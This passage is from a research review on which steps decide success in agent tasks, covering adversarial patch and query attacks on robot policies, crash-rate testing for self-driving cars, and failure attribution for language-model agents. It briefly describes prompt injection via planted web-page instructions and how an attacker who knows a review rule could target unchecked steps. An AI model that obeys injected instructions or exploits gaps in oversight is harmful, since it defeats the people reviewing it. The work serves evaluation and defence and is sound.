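Certification rates would be more informative if researchers weighted each step by the largest loss an action could cause there. The gate agent with an uncertified fatal step would then score 0 instead of 0.99. Measuring these losses requires replays like those in Sun and colleagues' driving experiment, but replaying even a sample of steps would help. A worst-case figure should come with the result of the strongest real attack, so that readers can see the gap between the two.

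Finally, a report should give lower quantiles of the return, such as the 5th percentile, and run enough episodes to estimate them. An agent that fails in 1% of episodes has an 82% chance of completing 20 episodes without a failure. It takes about 300 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

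## What follows for vehicles, robots and language-model agents?

Most of the attacks described so far took place in simulators, where the attacker could change the numbers entering the network, usually knew the network or could train against it, and could work out when a mistake would do the most harm. Someone attacking a real car or robot may lack some of these advantages, and none of them apply to a random fault.

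### What can a real attacker do?

An attacker may find it easier to put something in a robot camera's view than to alter the image on its way into the network. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) attacked models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They used a patch, a small pattern that covers part of the image, and it significantly lowered success rates both in simulation and on real robots. The patch stayed the same in every later frame, so this is closer to an attack on every step than to one on a few chosen steps. To perturb a single step, an attacker would have to make the pattern appear and vanish within a fraction of a second, or tamper with the robot's software.

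Not knowing the network's parameters seems to be less of an obstacle for an attacker. *BadWAM* (2026) presents an attack on robot models that predict future images as well as actions. The attacker sees only the commands the model sends to the robot, and searches for a small image change that alters those commands as much as possible. This cut one model's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1%. An attacker who can query the model therefore doesn't need its parameters, but may lose the benefit of good timing. When Yu and colleagues attacked Atari agents through a substitute network, timing made no difference in three of the four games.

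Foresight is the hardest of the attacker's advantages to justify. Wang, Han and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has access to the robot's entire trajectory. Their attacker sees only a short opening stretch and makes one patch for everything that follows, so it doesn't choose when to attack. The one-step attack on the TORCS driver, by contrast, relied on a model that predicted where the car would be three steps later.

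Some decisive moments are easy to foresee, though. Anyone at the roadside can see a car approaching a junction. An attacker who knows only that the decisive step will fall within a certain two seconds can perturb every step in that window. If the car makes ten decisions a second, that is 20 steps, or only about 0.3% of a ten-minute drive.

A brief attack can also do harm after it ends. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) added a patch to the camera images of a simulated robot arm, then removed it and let the same policy continue. They compared this with a patch of random content, and with random errors in the robot's actions as large as those the attack caused. The table shows how often the robot still completed its task in LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long manipulation tasks. Time is measured from when the patch first clearly changes the robot's actions.

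| Patch removed after | Adversarial patch | Random errors of the same size | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds (8 steps) | 70.7% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 seconds (16 steps) | 64.9% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2 seconds (40 steps) | 36.2% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

Random errors did far less harm, even when they always pushed in the same direction (87.0% after two seconds). As in Qiaoben and colleagues' Hopper experiment, the harm depended on both which wrong action was taken and how large it was.

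No object left the robot's workspace, and every failed episode ended because the robot ran out of steps. A better policy might have finished from the same position, so much of the loss may be recovery shortfall. The researchers didn't pick the most harmful moment for the attack, so a well-timed one might need less than two seconds. But they added the patch digitally, so this is evidence about the policy rather than about what someone could do to a physical robot.

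They also trained a version of the policy to act properly with the patch in view, and tested it in episodes that the original policy could still have completed if the patch had disappeared. The new version completed 47.4% of the tasks when it took over after 0.4 seconds and 20.5% when it took over after two seconds. With no defence, the robot completed 7.7%. A defence that detects the attack therefore has to act quickly.

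### Why ordinary mileage says little

If only a few states are decisive, a random fault will usually miss them. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, its camera glitches once in 10,000 steps, and one step in 1,000 is decisive. A glitch then occurs about every 17 minutes, but hits a decisive step only about every 280 hours. A tester who drives for 100 hours sees about 360 glitches and has a 70% chance that none of them does any harm. Someone who deliberately caused a glitch at a decisive step would still do harm, so a clean test does not show that the car is safe from attack.

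Even without faults or attackers, a tester has to drive a very long way to rule out rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a company that decides one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so its car must crash less than once per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident of that, the company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a crash, and would have to start again after changing the software.

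### Searching for the failures

Uesato and colleagues looked for a faster way to find failures in two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove on randomly generated tracks in TORCS, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In the other, a humanoid robot started in a random posture and had to stay standing.

They trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained it on data already collected from the agents' earlier, weaker versions during training. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

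To estimate how often an agent fails, they also tested risky conditions more often than they would normally occur, then corrected for this. If p(x) is the normal probability of starting condition x and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimate from n episodes is

(1/n) · Σ [p(x_i)/q(x_i)] · C_i,

where C_i is 1 if episode i fails and 0 otherwise. If the tester makes a difficult track 100 times more common than usual, for example, each crash on it counts as a hundredth of a crash.

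| Episodes needed | Driving, random testing | Driving, guided by the predictor | Humanoid, random testing | Humanoid, guided by the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median of five agents) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor found failures with an estimated 198 times fewer episodes than random testing in driving and 3,100 times fewer in the humanoid task. A random tester would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a single humanoid failure, and the agent had trained for fewer than that. The gain was much smaller for estimating the failure rate, because that requires covering every kind of failure instead of finding one.

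These are failures under normal conditions, with accurate observations, and the tests don't show which step of the episode was decisive.

The method also assumes that weak agents fail in roughly the same situations as strong ones, so it can miss failures when they don't. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, which replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It often worked well, but it found no failures for one humanoid agent that still failed from other starting conditions. They suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

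### Training traffic on the dangerous moments

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied a similar idea to moments within a drive. They trained the surrounding traffic to test a self-driving car. The other vehicles normally behave like real drivers, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in.

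Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this task because crashes were so rare that almost none of the training data carried information about them. Feng and colleagues therefore estimated at each step whether a crash was possible within a short time, such as a second. They deleted the steps where it wasn't and trained only on the remaining steps, joined together. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, describes this as removing the long spans when everyone behaves as expected and keeping moments such as another driver running a red light.

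In an experiment where the traffic only tried to cause crashes, the method removed 99.3% of the steps from the training data. Training worked on the remaining steps but made no progress on the full data. In the highway tests used to measure crash rates, the method removed 99.70% to 99.82% of steps.

Concentration also helps with the correction for unusual traffic. The weight for a drive is the product of one ratio per step, the normal probability of the traffic's move divided by its probability in the test. Over thousands of steps, this product can become extremely large or small, which makes the estimate unreliable. Where the traffic behaves normally, the ratio is exactly 1, so only the few altered steps affect the weight.

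On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 1 in 6 million drives of 400 metres with ordinary traffic, and in about 1 in 300 with the trained traffic. After the correction, both methods gave the same crash rate within the precision of the test. Reaching the chosen precision took about 91,000 drives with the trained traffic and 190 million with ordinary traffic.

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car on two tracks, with simulated vehicles fed into its software. They needed 156 drives on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. With ordinary traffic, they would have needed about 25 million and 21 million drives.

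Feng and colleagues identified moments when another vehicle could soon cause a crash, not moments when a wrong action by the car itself could. Their results therefore don't show that only 0.2% or 0.3% of driving steps are decisive. The straight, empty road in Spielberg and Azaria's example, for instance, would count as harmless by their test.

The harmless steps between two dangerous ones can also be misleading. In one of their simulated crashes, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, which opened a gap for another vehicle behind. The second vehicle changed lanes 2.8 seconds later and caused the crash. The 28 steps in between counted as uncritical, but the crash depended on both manoeuvres.

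### Which steps matter to a language-model agent?

A language-model agent works on a task by writing messages and calling tools such as a search engine or a command line. Each message or call can count as a decision. These agents usually make far fewer decisions per task than an agent playing an Atari game, so a single decision could matter more.

Shen and colleagues measured this directly in their study of search agents. They randomly sampled 70 questions from seven question-answering datasets, which gave 294 states, or about four per question. One question asks where the husband of the writer Ruth Scurr graduated. To answer it, the agent has to search for his name, search for his education, open the right page and read the answer.

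At each state, the agent chose its action several times, with no further randomness afterwards. The standard deviation of the final reward across these choices was almost zero in over half the states and above 0.4 in about 10%. If the reward is either 0 or 1, a standard deviation above 0.4 means that between 20% and 80% of the sampled actions led to a correct answer. That 10% is about 29 states across 70 questions, so most questions probably had no such state. Choosing search terms and pages mattered more than reading or answering, and the first few steps mattered more than later ones.

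Shen and colleagues trained agents with 3 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They updated the 4-billion-parameter agent, which could take up to 32 steps per question, only on actions from states that seemed critical. This used 72% fewer actions than the standard method and raised the average score from 57.4 to 59.2. The gain is small, but it suggests that agents can be trained without most of the other actions.

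However, the measure covers only actions that the agent might choose itself. If an agent picks a safe command 99.9% of the time and one that ruins the task 0.1% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.03, so the state looks unimportant. But an attacker who plants instructions in a web page might get the agent to choose the ruinous command. That command's action loss is almost the whole reward, so the state is decisive in the sense used for Atari. The 10% figure is therefore the share of states where the agent's own variation matters, and the share with at least one disastrous action could be much higher.

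This also affects how to find critical states. Shen and colleagues use the agent's uncertainty as a substitute for resampling that takes less computation, because uncertainty tended to be higher in critical states. Their effect size implies that the agent is more uncertain in a random critical state than in a random uncritical one about 71% of the time. Part of this difference follows from the method, since an agent that always picks the same action can't show any variation in reward. Qu and colleagues instead attacked Atari agents only when the agents were confident. Uncertainty may be a reasonable guide to where an agent will go wrong by itself, but a poor one to where an attacker could do the most harm.

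### Finding the decisive error afterwards

Other researchers start from failed runs and look for the step that caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. When a run has several such errors, they choose the earliest.

The definition assumes that the agent's later actions are correct too, which is closer to perfect play than to how the agent actually behaves. Taken literally, it would count the first mistake as decisive even if that mistake did no harm, because correcting it also removes every later mistake. In practice, the people labelling the runs looked for the most serious error.

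Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels and settled those by discussion. In the resulting dataset, Who&When, runs from automatically designed systems have at most ten steps, while those from a hand-built system have up to 130.

The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. For the longest runs, accuracy on the exact step fell almost to zero.

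Later methods have done better. *FALAT* (2026) traces how the steps depend on each other. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave newer language models the whole run and asked for the decisive step. The table shows how often each method identified the exact step.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, in the original study | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, checking one step at a time | 20.4% | 7.9% |
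| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5, in CatchBench | 45.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in CatchBench | 45.2% to 50.0% | Not tested |

Even strong models from 2026 therefore miss the labelled step in about half of the short runs. In some of these cases, the label itself may be doubtful.

A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids doubtful labels by using deliberately inserted errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This gave them 12,326 runs in which a single wrong step was enough to cause failure, which is good evidence that one error can ruin an agent's work in many kinds of task. But because the benchmark leaves out the insertions that did no harm, it can't be used to estimate how common decisive steps are. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found surface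 cues in the benchmark that can help a model guess the answer, so a high score may not mean that the model has understood the failure.

### Fatal steps and recoverable ones

A language-model agent can often check its work and undo a mistake, unlike a Pong player who has missed the ball. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026; not the CatchBench group) studied how often agents do this in command-line programming tasks. They examined 610 successful and 1,184 failed runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

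In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it, usually within about five steps. In the failed runs, the decisive error typically came at step 7 of 27. The agent had no chance to recover afterwards in 39% of the failed runs, while in 44% it had at least three steps in which it could still have recovered.

The researchers marked a run as lost from the point after which the agent made no successful correction, but they note that recovery may still have been possible. Their figures therefore describe what these agents did and don't establish whether a perfect player could have recovered.

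In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project folder, but the command failed without an error message, and GPT-5 built a whole website in the wrong place. The researchers marked the run as lost from step 6, and the first error message appeared at step 23. Even then, a perfect player could presumably have copied the files into the right folder if enough steps remained. The task part of the loss was therefore small, and almost all of the loss was recovery shortfall. Deleting the only copy of a file or sending a payment to the wrong person would be different, because the agent may have no way to fix the mistake.

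Successful and failed runs had visible signs of error about equally often. But the agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs. In the failed runs, they did so before the run was lost only 37% of the time. Better checking could therefore make many decisive steps harmless. The models in this study are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may already recover more often.

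Working in smaller steps may help too. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compares programming agents and finds that SWE-agent usually takes two to three times as many steps as OpenHands. SWE-agent's failed runs were 13% to 19% longer than its successful ones, while OpenHands's were 31% to 83% longer. The study suggests that a wrong step does less damage when steps are smaller. That is plausible, but the length of a failed run is only indirect evidence of how much damage one step did.

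### Should testing and review start with the decisive steps?

Human reviewers can't check every step of every run, so it makes sense to start where mistakes do the most damage. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, ten of them decisive, and a rule selects 100 steps that include six of the ten. Reviewing 100 random steps would find one decisive step on average. The rule finds six times as many for the same effort, but it leaves four unchecked.

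Checking only some of the steps where an error would be harmful protects better against accidents than against attacks. If errors occur at random and reviewers correct those they see, checking six of ten equally harmful steps removes 60% of the expected loss. But an attacker who knows how the steps are chosen can target one of the other four, and if one wrong action there is enough to ruin the run, the checks don't improve the worst-case return at all.

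Current rules miss many decisive steps, as the Beamrider deaths in Grushin and colleagues' experiment suggest. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished runs by language-model agents and judge whether each was already lost. It was right about 82% of the runs it flagged, but it found at most 28.8% of the lost runs. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no recovery. It found only 18.2% of the lost runs when it knew the task's name but not its requirements, so a reviewer should have the full instructions.

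In CatchBench, no method gave a good early warning of failure on a set of customer-service tasks. Even with the whole run available, the best method ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results are a reason not to rely on a ranking alone, but they don't justify spreading effort evenly. Uesato and colleagues and Feng and colleagues concentrate on dangerous cases while giving every other case some chance of being tested. A poor rule for choosing cases then makes the test slower and noisier but doesn't bias the estimate. However, failures the rule overlooks stay as rare as usual, so a short test will probably miss them.

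Reviewers could do the same by checking the selected steps and a random sample of the rest. In the example above, four of the 900 unselected steps are decisive. Checking 50 of the 900 at random would find only 0.22 decisive steps per run on average, but about 22 over 100 such runs. Each checked step represents 18 unselected ones, so the reviewers could estimate that their rule missed about 400 decisive steps across those runs, or 40% of the total.

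Actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or sending money, should be checked whatever score the rule gives them. The check has to include the assumptions behind the action. In the study of programming agents, acting on an unverified assumption was the most common cause of a decisive error (30.7%), and it often happened many steps before any sign of trouble. A reviewer who sees only a sensible-looking payment or deletion may not notice that the agent chose the wrong account or folder much earlier.
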